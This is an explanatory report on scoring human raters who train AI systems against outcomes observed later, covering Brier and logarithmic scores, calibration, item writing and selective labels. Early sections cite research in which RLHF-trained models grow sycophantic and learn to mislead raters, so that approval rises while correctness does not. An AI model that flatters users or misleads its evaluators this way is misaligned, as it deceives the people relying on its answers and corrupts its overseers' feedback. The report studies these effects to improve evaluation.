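# Scoring human raters against outcomes that are observed later

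## What it means to score a rater against a later outcome

A rater is a person whose judgements developers use to train or evaluate an AI system. Later events settle some of those judgements, such as whether a forecast will come true, whether a factual claim is correct, or whether a piece of advice will work. To score a rater against a later outcome, an organiser records the judgement when the rater makes it, waits for the outcome, and grades the rater on how close the judgement came. The organiser can then use the grade to set the rater's pay and to decide how heavily the rater's labels count in training.

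The idea is older than language models. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that state a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain. In the 2010s IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran tournaments that graded thousands of people's forecasts of geopolitical events in the same way.

### How human judgements train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next words in a very large body of text, which alone does not make it a useful assistant. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually recognise one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability. In RLHF, people define the objective during training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needs a designer to specify it beforehand (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

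*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known version of the method, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The difference between two answers' numbers is the model's estimate of the log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other, so raters should prefer an answer that scores 1 point higher about 73% of the time. Finally, the language model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty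 for straying too far from the original model.

No rater looks at the answers in that last step. The reward model was trained on raters' rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and it scored 256,000 new answers in each training run, so it could repeat the raters' mistakes many times.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside a newer method that uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer (by running tests on code, for instance). Human raters still contribute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of its crowd workers.

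### How the rater's errors become the model's errors

Random labeling errors do less damage than one might expect. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a public set of comparisons, then trained reward models on the result. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank by half only after about 16% of the labels were swapped for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. Noise is still not quite harmless, because with half the labels swapped, which leaves no information, the scores tended to follow the length of the answer.

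Errors that raters share are a different matter, because they all push the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse one such error, a liking for answers that agree with the user even when the user is wrong. For light training their result comes down to a short formula:

change in agreement ≈ β × Cov(agreement, reward)

Here β is the strength of the training, and the covariance is taken over the answers the model would have given without it. If answers that endorse the user's mistake earn more reward on average than answers that correct it, training makes the model endorse more mistakes. The researchers looked for this bias in public reward models. They took factual questions to which the user had attached a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and compared the scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on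 roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the best-scoring of several answers, agreement with the error rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The experiment measures the bias in the reward models but does not trace it to particular raters. The link to raters comes from the theory and from earlier work in which people favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared raters' judgments with an answer key. The raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, they approved the models' output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering setups, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models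 were tiny by 2026 standards, so the figures should not be applied to current systems. But the problem was visible only when the raters' approval was checked against the key. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) offers part of an explanation. In that study, people preferred more assertive answers, and their overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors.

### One pair of answers, two judgements

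Suppose that in late January a user asks an AI system whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve a certain drug by 30 June. The system produces two answers. Answer A argues that the FDA will approve the drug in time, and Answer B argues that the agency will ask for more data and miss the date. A rater reads both, gives a probability of approval by 30 June, and says which answer is better written.

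The forecast is a verifiable judgement, meaning that some later observation can show it to be right or wrong. On 1 July anyone can look up what the FDA did and see which answer had the forecast right. The verdict on the writing is a preference that nothing the FDA does can settle, and two careful raters can disagree about it indefinitely without either being mistaken.

An ordinary preference label records only which answer the rater chose, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the answer won for its forecast or its style. An organiser who wants to use outcomes therefore has to ask raters about the two separately. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) similarly recommends, on philosophical grounds, splitting the raters' task into separate dimensions and deciding what their judgement is supposed to contribute to each.

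In this report, an item is one question or output that a rater judges. The ground truth is the answer the organiser scores the judgement against, which in the drug example is the FDA's published decision. It can contain errors, for example if a clerk misreads the record. An item resolves when the organiser records its ground truth. The horizon is the time from judgement to resolution, which is a little over five months for the drug.

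### The scoring cycle

The organiser first writes the item so that two people who look up the answer later will agree on it. "Will the drug succeed?" is too vague for this, but "Will the FDA's public database show an approval of this drug dated on or before 30 June?" comes much closer.

The rater enters a probability, say 70%, and the system stores it with the date so that nobody can revise it with hindsight. A plain yes would lose information, since raters who are 51% sure and 99% sure would both answer yes.

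Training seldom stops for the five months it takes to observe the outcome, so the rater's labels may well enter the reward model before anyone knows how good they are.

In July the organiser looks up the decision, records it, and computes a score. Under Brier's rule, the score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with approval coded as 1 and no approval as 0, so lower is better. The 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the FDA approved the drug and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it did not. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way. A single score is little evidence of a rater's skill, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten, and a rater who gave 70% to a drug that failed may have judged its chances perfectly. The organiser needs many resolved items before the average is a useful measure of skill.

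The score then feeds into pay, and some payment schemes reward raters for exaggerating their confidence. Wen and colleagues paid their programming raters $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, a correct verdict earned $4 and a wrong one $2, and "unsure" earned $2. A rater who was only 60% sure could therefore expect $5.80 from claiming certainty but $3.20 from claiming 75%. The researchers knew this, but they wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warned readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability. A proper scoring rule, such as Brier's, removes the reason to exaggerate.

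Finally, the organiser adjusts the weight of the rater's labels. When the reward model is next trained, labels from a rater with a good record on drug approvals count for more, including labels on items whose outcomes are not yet known.

### Calibration and discrimination

A rater's scores reflect a mix of two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A rater is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

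A rater can be well calibrated without being able to tell cases apart, and can tell cases apart without being well calibrated. Suppose the FDA goes on to approve 60 of 100 drugs. Anna says 60% for every drug, so she is perfectly calibrated but tells the organiser nothing about any particular drug. Ben says 55% for each of the 60 that win approval and 45% for each of the 40 that do not. He is poorly calibrated, since everything he put at 55% happened, but he sorted the drugs without a mistake. Ben's average Brier score is about 0.20, which is better than Anna's 0.24. His forecasts are also far more useful for training, because an organiser who notices the pattern can move them towards 0 and 1. No such adjustment can separate the drugs in Anna's forecasts, because she gave them all the same probability.

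### What organisers use in place of outcomes

Most projects check raters without waiting for outcomes. They compare raters with each other, compare them with the organiser's own staff, or test them on gold items, which are items mixed in with the rest whose answers the organiser already knows.

Agreement among raters is the easiest measure to compute. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, who had produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Many projects publish no such figure. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found agreement statistics missing from most methodology sections of major RLHF papers. When agreement decides pay, a rater earns most by guessing what the others will say. Suppose nine raters have read the drug company's press release and put the chance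 of approval at 80%, while a tenth has read the trial data and puts it at 20%. If the FDA rejects the drug, the tenth rater has the worst agreement score but the best Brier score, 0.04 against 0.64 for each of the others (lower is better). The tenth rater could have been lucky once, but if the pattern holds over fifty drugs, the agreement score has been penalising the most accurate rater.

Agreement between raters can still be informative. Coyne points out that when raters are tracking a real standard, their agreement is a sign that they have found it. It is weaker evidence when they share a misconception or are swayed by the same confident tone, as the work on sycophancy and misleading answers suggests can happen. When raters are meant to represent a varied public, high agreement is not even desirable.

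Comparing raters with staff serves another purpose. Ouyang and colleagues chose their raters using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels, both on comparisons and on flagging sensitive speech. Coyne calls this arrangement extension, because the raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Agreement with staff is the right test for that purpose, but it is a poor test of who can forecast an FDA decision unless the staff are good at forecasting such decisions themselves.

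Scoring a rater against a later outcome can also be a weak test of effort. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a rater who judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. This rater agrees with an expert with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how closely their tastes match. If c is 0.2, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 60% of the time, and one who flips a coin on half the items agrees 55% of the time. Detecting that five-point gap takes many checks. On three of the four real datasets they examined, separating good raters from careless ones took between 100 and 500 expert checks per rater, even on optimistic assumptions.

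What a gold item measures depends on where its known answer comes from. If a staff member supplied the answer as a matter of opinion, the item measures agreement with staff. If the answer comes from a factual record, the item tests accuracy against a real outcome whose horizon has already passed. Such items are a weaker test of forecasting, because a rater asked about last year's FDA decision may remember it or look it up. A high score then reflects attention and a good memory rather than the ability to predict an outcome five months ahead.

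Scoring raters against later outcomes doesn't help much when they are judging which answer is better written. Liu and colleagues explain that the quality of the finished model doesn't work as a grade for individual raters, because it is known only late and developers pool each person's labels with those of many other people and often with AI-generated data. They propose showing a rater the same pair of answers twice and checking whether the choice stays the same, which tests the rater's care without assuming that either choice is correct.

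## Choosing judgements an outcome can check and writing them so that they resolve

Raters tell an AI developer many things that no outcome will ever confirm or refute, so an organiser begins by working out what, if anything, could settle each judgement. Suppose that in late January a hospital pharmacist asks an AI system whether to sign a one-year contract for an older medicine or wait for the new drug that the FDA is reviewing. A rater who reads the system's answers might make any of these judgements:

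| Kind of judgement | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated event | The FDA will approve the new drug by 30 June | The FDA's published decision |
| Factual claim | The drug's main trial had more than 500 patients, as the answer states | The trial's public record |
| Verdict of a slower judge | A pharmacologist who studies the answer for three hours will call its summary of the trial fair | The pharmacologist's verdict |
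| Consequence for the user | If the pharmacist waits, the hospital will run short of medicine before September | The hospital's stock records |
| Preference | The answer has the right tone | Nothing |

A factual claim resolves at once but, like a gold item taken from a factual record, it tests a rater's care more than their foresight. Dated events test foresight better but take the longest to resolve. The consequences of advice are closest to what a developer cares about, but they depend on luck and on what the user did with the advice. Users can also rate advice again after living with its consequences, though that rating is still partly a matter of taste.

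### Splitting a mixed judgement

Answer A tells the pharmacist to wait, and Answer B says to sign. A rater who says "A is better" may expect the FDA to approve the drug, dislike long contracts, or find A easier to read. To separate these reasons, the organiser can ask what news would change the rater's mind. Anything the rater names, such as a rejection by the FDA, can become a separate item. The organiser then asks how much better or worse Answer A would be if the FDA approved the drug in time, and if it did not.

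Suppose the rater puts Answer A ahead by 3 points if approval comes by 30 June and behind by 5 points otherwise, because the hospital would then have to buy the older medicine at a higher price. If p is the rater's probability of approval, the expected advantage of Answer A is

3p − 5(1 − p) = 8p − 5

which is positive when p is above 62.5%. A rater who gives approval a 70% chance prefers A by 0.6 points. A colleague who gives it 55% prefers B by 0.6 points, although the two have exactly the same preferences. In July the organiser can score the 70% and the 55%, but not the 3 and the 5. Those two numbers may contain further predictions, for instance about the price of the older medicine, and the organiser can split these off in the same way. Each split takes up more of the rater's time, so in practice it makes sense to stop after the one or two predictions that matter most.

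The organiser should still ask for the overall verdict rather than calculate it from the parts. *Judging facts, judging norms* criticises the common assumption that a model can be trained to make normative judgements using labels that only record which facts are present.

### Using a slower judge as the ground truth

Some judgements, such as whether an answer summarises a trial fairly, can't be checked against a later event but would improve with more time. For these, the organiser can give a trusted judge hours instead of minutes and score raters on how well they predicted the judge's verdict.

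Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, took part in a small exploratory test on Foretold, an online prediction platform. She picked ten claims from a history of industrialisation in Europe and spent three minutes on each to record a first estimate. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. A random draw selected eight of the ten for her to study. The forecasters did not know which ones it would select, so they had a reason to try hard on all of them. The same eight checks could cover a hundred claims if the organisers raised the reward for each checked claim to match.

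The organisers paid each forecaster a base sum, plus an amount that depended on how far the forecaster beat the group's combined forecast. After seeing the results, they doubled the payments because the scoring had been too harsh.

The 19 forecasters in the main group, most of whom were already interested in forecasting, did well. Their average forecast scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that turns out to be true. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates and the forecasts of a later group of crowdworkers both scored about as badly as giving a 5% chance to something that then happens. The crowdworkers, who earned about $15 an hour with a $35 bonus for the best three, put in less effort than the main group and had a harder task, since they did not know whose verdict they were predicting. Forecasts from the main group cost about 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand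 directly and delivered about 73% as much value per unit of cost.

Eight claims and one judge are very little evidence. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their probabilities removed, before she reached her verdicts. She thought this saved her up to an hour on some questions, but it may have let the forecasters influence the verdicts they were predicting. An organiser who uses a slow judge to score raters should probably accept the extra time and keep the raters' notes from the judge.

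Raters also need enough time to think. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, wanted to train algorithms to predict people's slow judgements from their fast ones. They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people made rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the other, they judged whether statements by US politicians and journalists were true, and the researchers used verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact as the answer key. For an estimate, people gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it for another 60 seconds, and then had a final 180 seconds. For a political statement, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and people could search the web.

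The slow judgements were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. On political statements, the slow judgements had an average Brier score of 0.242, only slightly better than the 0.25 people would have earned by always answering 50%. The 0.242 comes from a comparison model that predicted everyone would give the true answer with full confidence, since that model's mean squared error equals people's average Brier score. The best algorithm predicted the slow judgements on political statements only a little better than a constant guess of 50% did, with an error of 0.123 against 0.137.

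A judgement made after six minutes with a search engine is therefore a poor substitute for ground truth. PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers do better, but Evans and colleagues point out that a fact-checker's verdict is also a judgement, just an especially slow one. The organiser can at least test whether a slow judge's verdicts are stable. Van Nostrand's answers changed little when she spent three more hours on each of two claims and, a week later, reread her notes on the others and judged them again.

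### Writing an item that resolves

Metaculus, a platform where thousands of people forecast public events, compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. Its administrators follow the written text wherever they can, because if two careful readers understood a question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. For the new drug, a workable item might read:

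> Will the FDA approve this drug for adults with this condition between 1 February and 30 June, US Eastern time? The answer is Yes if the FDA's public database shows an approval, including an accelerated approval, dated within that period. Otherwise it is No, even if the company withdraws its application. The organiser will check the database on 15 July. If the database is unavailable, the organiser will use the FDA's announcements. If those are unavailable too, the organiser will not score the item.

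Much of this follows the advice in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and resolved them a few months later. One question, whether the FDA would approve an eye drug called reproxalap by 31 December 2025, was very close to the example here. The researchers told the agents to define every important term, give start and end dates, and state the time zone. A person should be able to find the answer in about ten minutes.

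The source that settles a question has to be available on the day the organiser checks it. A database or monthly report that has appeared for years is usually safe, but a question about a consultancy's future estimate may never resolve, because the consultancy may not publish one. Figures for a given month also tend to come out weeks later, so the organiser should set the date of the check to allow for the delay. When a named source disappears, Metaculus's administrators look for an equivalent, unless the question gives other instructions. It is safer to name the replacement before anyone knows which raters it would favour.

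Vague ideas need a measurable proxy. Bosse and colleagues suggest replacing a question about war between China and Taiwan with one about whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. This question is easier to check, but it can resolve "no" even though a war has started, for example if the war begins with a naval blockade and no missiles are fired.

An item also needs a way to resolve as No. "Has the company hidden trial data?" has none, because a leak could prove that the company hid data but nothing could prove that it didn't. If the organiser annuls the item whenever no leak appears, every scored case is a Yes, and raters do best by answering 100% whatever they believe. Adding a deadline and a source solves this: "Will the FDA publish a finding by 30 June that the company withheld trial data?" Deadlines do not remove every bias, because if the event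 can happen early, the item may resolve as Yes months before it could resolve as No.

Finally, the answer should be uncertain. Bosse and colleagues aimed for questions to which a good forecaster would give between 5% and 95%. They found that one common type of question, whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, almost always resolved as No. A rater who has noticed this pattern can score well on these questions without knowing anything about the plan.

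### How often items fail

Some carefully written items still fail. Metaculus's administrators resolve a question as ambiguous when they cannot establish what happened. They annul it when the facts are clear but the question does not fit them, for example because an agency changed how it counts something. In both cases nobody gets a score, so the raters' work on the item is wasted.

Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. Their own system kept only 1,499 of 14,073 candidate questions. To estimate its annulment rate, they had an expert resolve a random 100 of its questions by hand. Three needed annulling, which gave an estimate of 3.9%. With so few failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus. All three failures came from missing data. In one case, a US government shutdown stopped an agency from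 collecting the figures, and in the other two, the named sources did not publish what the question needed.

The automated resolver made four mistakes on the same 100 questions, which gives an estimated error rate of 4.9%, with a range of 1.6% to 9.8%. Two were wrong answers, one in each direction, and two were questions it should have annulled. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

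Any resolver would face some of this difficulty. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, a summary from the company that built the system, explains that finding nothing in a search is weak evidence that an obscure bureaucratic event did not happen. The Gemini agents wrongly resolved a question about additions to a US sanctions list for this reason. Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, or about 325 hours for the full set. A sensible compromise is to have people check a random sample, plus every question on which the agents disagree (131 in this case).

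### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Suppose the organiser records the opposite of the true outcome for 5% of items, at random. If a rater's probability is a distance d from the true outcome, the rater scores d² when the record is right and (1 − d)² when it is wrong. For well-calibrated raters the average comes to

recorded Brier score = 0.05 + 0.8 × true Brier score

The table applies this to four calibrated raters, each of whom is equally confident about every item.

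| Confidence in the likelier outcome | True average score | Recorded average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.218 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.122 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.050 |

Random errors do not change the order of these raters on average, but they shrink the gaps between them by a fifth, so the organiser needs more items to tell the raters apart. The errors worsen the best raters' scores most and don't affect the score of someone who always answers 50%. They also give raters who know about them a reason to hedge. Someone who is 90% sure of an approval should expect the organiser to record one only 86% of the time, and gets the best expected score by reporting 86%.

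Errors that all go in the same direction can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 30 of 100 events happen, but the resolver overlooks five of them and records No. A rater who gives every event a 25% chance will then score slightly better than one who gives every event the correct 30%. An organiser can find such errors by checking a random sample of the No answers by hand. Saving the evidence behind each resolution also helps, as does correcting the scores when someone finds a mistake, which Metaculus sometimes does.

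### When the outcome appears only for the option taken

Some outcomes are never observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Judges do not release defendants at random, so the cases with known outcomes are a skewed sample.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the same problem while advising a company that made small loans. If a model recommended refusing a loan that a loan officer had approved, the repayment data showed whether the borrower defaulted. If the model recommended approving a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment data to check because the loan was never made.

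The pharmacist's choice has the same effect. If the pharmacist signs the contract, nobody will learn whether waiting would have left the hospital short of medicine, and the organiser has to annul that item. The forecast about the FDA can still be scored, because the agency will decide on the drug whatever the pharmacist does. This is a good reason to prefer items about events that the advice cannot affect.

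Selective labels are the biggest problem when the raters' verdicts determine which answers users see. Suppose raters judge 100 pieces of advice and approve 60. Users follow those 60, and 48 turn out well. Users never see the other 40, so the raters may have been right about all or none of them. Their overall accuracy could be anything from 48% to 88%.

The organiser can narrow this range by acting on a random sample of the rejected items. If the organiser releases 10 of the 40 and 4 turn out well, the best estimate is that 16 of the 40 would have. The raters were then right to reject about 24, which puts their overall accuracy at about 72%. Ten items is a small sample, so the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, but that range is still much narrower than before.

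Statistical corrections after the fact are less reliable. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard methods for adjusting a skewed sample often fail on selective labels, even if the data include everything relevant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates only under two assumptions. Among cases that look the same in the data, chance must determine which outcomes are observed, and every type of case must have some probability of being observed. The first assumption fails if a judge acts on something nobody recorded, such as a defendant's manner in court. A random draw from all the rejected items satisfies both assumptions.

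Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a method called contraction for when nobody can randomise the decisions. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The analyst starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released and removes those a model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The analyst then compares failures to return among the remaining defendants with those among the defendants the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair only if the judges received similar cases. An organiser could do something similar with lenient and strict raters, as long as the system assigned items to them at random.

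Ignoring the missing outcomes is risky when a model learns from the results. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model learns only from the cases it accepted, all of which turn out well. Training pushes the model's one adjustable number to the highest value allowed, which can be arbitrarily far from the correct value.

Random selection has ethical limits, because an organiser cannot give users advice that raters consider dangerous just to see what happens. Drawing only from answers that the raters narrowly rejected is safer, but it leaves their firmest rejections untested. Medicine has a similar problem when a patient's treatment determines whether anyone can observe their recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) collects experts' guesses about what would have happened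 to such patients, and evaluates these cases separately from those with a known outcome. An organiser can also ask a slow judge to guess what would have happened if users had received the rejected advice, but should keep scores based on these guesses separate from scores based on real outcomes.

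## Choosing the scoring rule

Once an item resolves, the organiser needs a formula that turns the rater's probability and the outcome into a score. With a poor formula, raters score better by reporting probabilities they don't believe, and the organiser trains on distorted labels.

A scoring rule is proper if raters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The expected score is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the rater's own probabilities.

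### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

Suppose a rater believes that the FDA will approve the drug with probability p, and reports r. The Brier score will be (1 − r)² if the FDA approves the drug and r² if it does not, so the rater expects

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a rater believes an event has probability p and reports r, their expected Brier score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The report affects only the first term, which is zero when the report matches the belief and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. A rater who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%. Reporting 90% adds 0.2², or 0.04, which worsens the expected score to 0.25.

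Absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, looks simpler, but raters scored this way do best by rounding every belief to 0% or 100%. A rater who believes the chance is 70% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%. The organiser therefore learns only which side of 50% each belief is on.

Transforming a proper score can accidentally make it improper. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a "Brier Index", which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, and called it strictly proper. A reader pointed out that for a single forecast the square root turns the squared error back into the absolute error, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which publishes the index, acknowledged the mistake. A proper score stays proper if you add a constant or multiply by a positive number,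 but taking a square root can make it improper. The index still ranks forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores, so it works for displaying results, but it would be a bad basis for rewarding single items.

### The logarithmic score and confident errors

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the rater gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper. The table shows the scores a rater gets when an event does not happen, with the sign of the logarithmic score reversed so that lower is better for both.

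| Probability the rater gave the event | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns forecasters about extreme probabilities. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions to avoid infinite penalties.

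In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) describe the choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores as a value judgement about which errors matter. Suppose one rater reports 40% for an event with a 50% chance, and another reports 0.1% for an event with a 1% chance. On average, the Brier score penalises the first error over 120 times as heavily as the second, while the logarithmic score penalises it only about one and a half times as heavily. The logarithmic score therefore suits items about rare dangers, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a great deal.

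The Brier score is the safer default for most other items because recorded outcomes contain errors. If a clerk enters the wrong outcome for an item that a rater put at 99.9%, the logarithmic penalty is as large as the total for ten items answered at 50%, while the Brier penalty is only as large as the total for four.

The choice of scoring rule also affects how hard raters work. Under a proper score, raters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but they may still decide that research isn't worth the time. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models an expert who must predict how a biased coin will land tomorrow and can flip it today at a fixed cost per flip. Proper scores differ in how strongly they encourage the expert to keep flipping.

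Suppose reading a drug's trial data would move a rater's forecast from 70% to either 90% or 50%, with equal chances. Reading the data would improve the expected Brier score by 0.04. If research would instead move a forecast from 2% to either 4% or 0%, again with equal chances, the expected gain would be only 0.0004, a hundredth as much. Under the logarithmic score, the two gains would be 0.10 and 0.014, a ratio of only about seven. An organiser who wants raters to investigate unlikely events has to use the logarithmic score or attach a much larger reward to each Brier point.

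### The general form

The Brier and logarithmic scores belong to one large family, which Leonard Savage described in 1971 and Gneiting and Raftery set out in a more general form in 2007. Let G(p) be the score that an honest rater with belief p expects, with higher scores now being better. Any strictly convex G, meaning a curve that bends upwards everywhere, produces a strictly proper score:

S(r, x) = G(r) + G′(r)(x − r)

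Here r is the report, x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and G′(r) is the slope of the curve G at r. The score is the height at x of the tangent to the curve at r. A rater who believes the event has probability p therefore expects a score equal to the tangent's height at p. Because G is strictly convex, it lies above the tangent everywhere except at r, so the rater's expected score reaches its maximum, G(p), only when r = p.

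Choosing G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) gives the logarithmic score. An organiser who cares most about a particular range of probabilities, perhaps because a safety decision depends on whether a risk is above 5%, can choose a G that bends more sharply in that range.

### What a Brier score is made of

A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows how much calibration and discrimination each contribute to a rater's average Brier score:

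Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the items. If a share b of the events happened, uncertainty equals b(1 − b), which is the score a rater would get by giving every event the probability b. To find the other two terms, the organiser groups the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and b.

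Suppose Carla forecasts 30 drug decisions, and the FDA approves 15 of the drugs.

| Carla's forecast | Drugs | Approved | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 | (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.04 | (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.027 | 0.027 |

Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Carla's Brier score is 0.25 + 0.027 − 0.027 = 0.25. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored the same. Carla does know something about the drugs, but her overconfidence exactly cancels the benefit of that knowledge. If the organiser had read her 90% as 70% and her 10% as 30%, her score would have been 0.223.

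A Brier score means little unless you know which items were rated, because its uncertainty term depends on how often the outcome occurs among them. If the FDA approves 90% of the drugs in a batch, a rater who gives every drug a 90% chance of approval scores 0.09 without reading anything about them.

Small samples make the decomposition unreliable. A perfectly calibrated rater who gives ten drugs a 90% chance will see seven or fewer approvals about 7% of the time, so Carla's 90% forecasts alone do not prove that she is overconfident. On average, chance gaps like this also make miscalibration look larger than it is. Sorting the forecasts into finer groups makes the problem worse, but the organiser has to round the forecasts to use coarser ones.

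*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) addresses another difficulty, which arises when items cover mixed topics. A base rate makes sense if every item is about drug approvals, but if the items also cover elections and share prices, the share of Yes answers depends on how the organiser happened to word them. Rewriting "Will the FDA approve the drug?" as "Will the FDA fail to approve the drug?" leaves the Brier score unchanged but can change all three terms of its decomposition. Merkle and Hartman average the results over many ways of matching up the answers. If there are enough items, it is simpler to decompose the score separately for each topic.

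### Labels without probabilities

Many raters give only a yes or no. Accuracy, the share of labels that turn out to be right, is a poor way to score them when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose raters check AI answers for factual errors, and 5% of the answers contain one. A rater who labels every answer "no error" without reading it is 95% accurate. A careful rater who catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the error-free answers is only 89.5% accurate.

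Unequal rewards can fix this. If a correct "error" label earns a points and a correct "no error" label earns b points, a rater does best by flagging an answer when they think the chance of an error is above b/(a + b). With 19 points for a correct flag and 1 point for a correct "no error", the threshold is 5%. The rater who flags nothing then averages 0.95 points per answer, as does one who flags everything, while the careful rater averages about 1.6. The organiser should set the threshold according to how many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch one more error.

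Another approach is to let raters skip items they are unsure about. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) describes a payment scheme for crowdworkers that does this. In its example, the reward starts at 10 cents and depends on the worker's answers to three gold items. Each correct answer doubles the reward, up to 80 cents, a skipped item leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker should therefore answer whenever they are more than 50% sure.

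With only two possible answers, even a guess is right half the time, so the threshold must be higher. For a threshold of 75%, the reward can start at about 34 cents and rise by a third with each correct answer, to 45, 60 and 80 cents. A worker who is 60% sure does better to skip, because answering multiplies the expected reward by 0.6 × 4/3 = 0.8. At 90% the multiplier is 1.2, so answering is better. Shah and Zhou extend the scheme to several confidence levels, such as "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure", each with its own multipliers.

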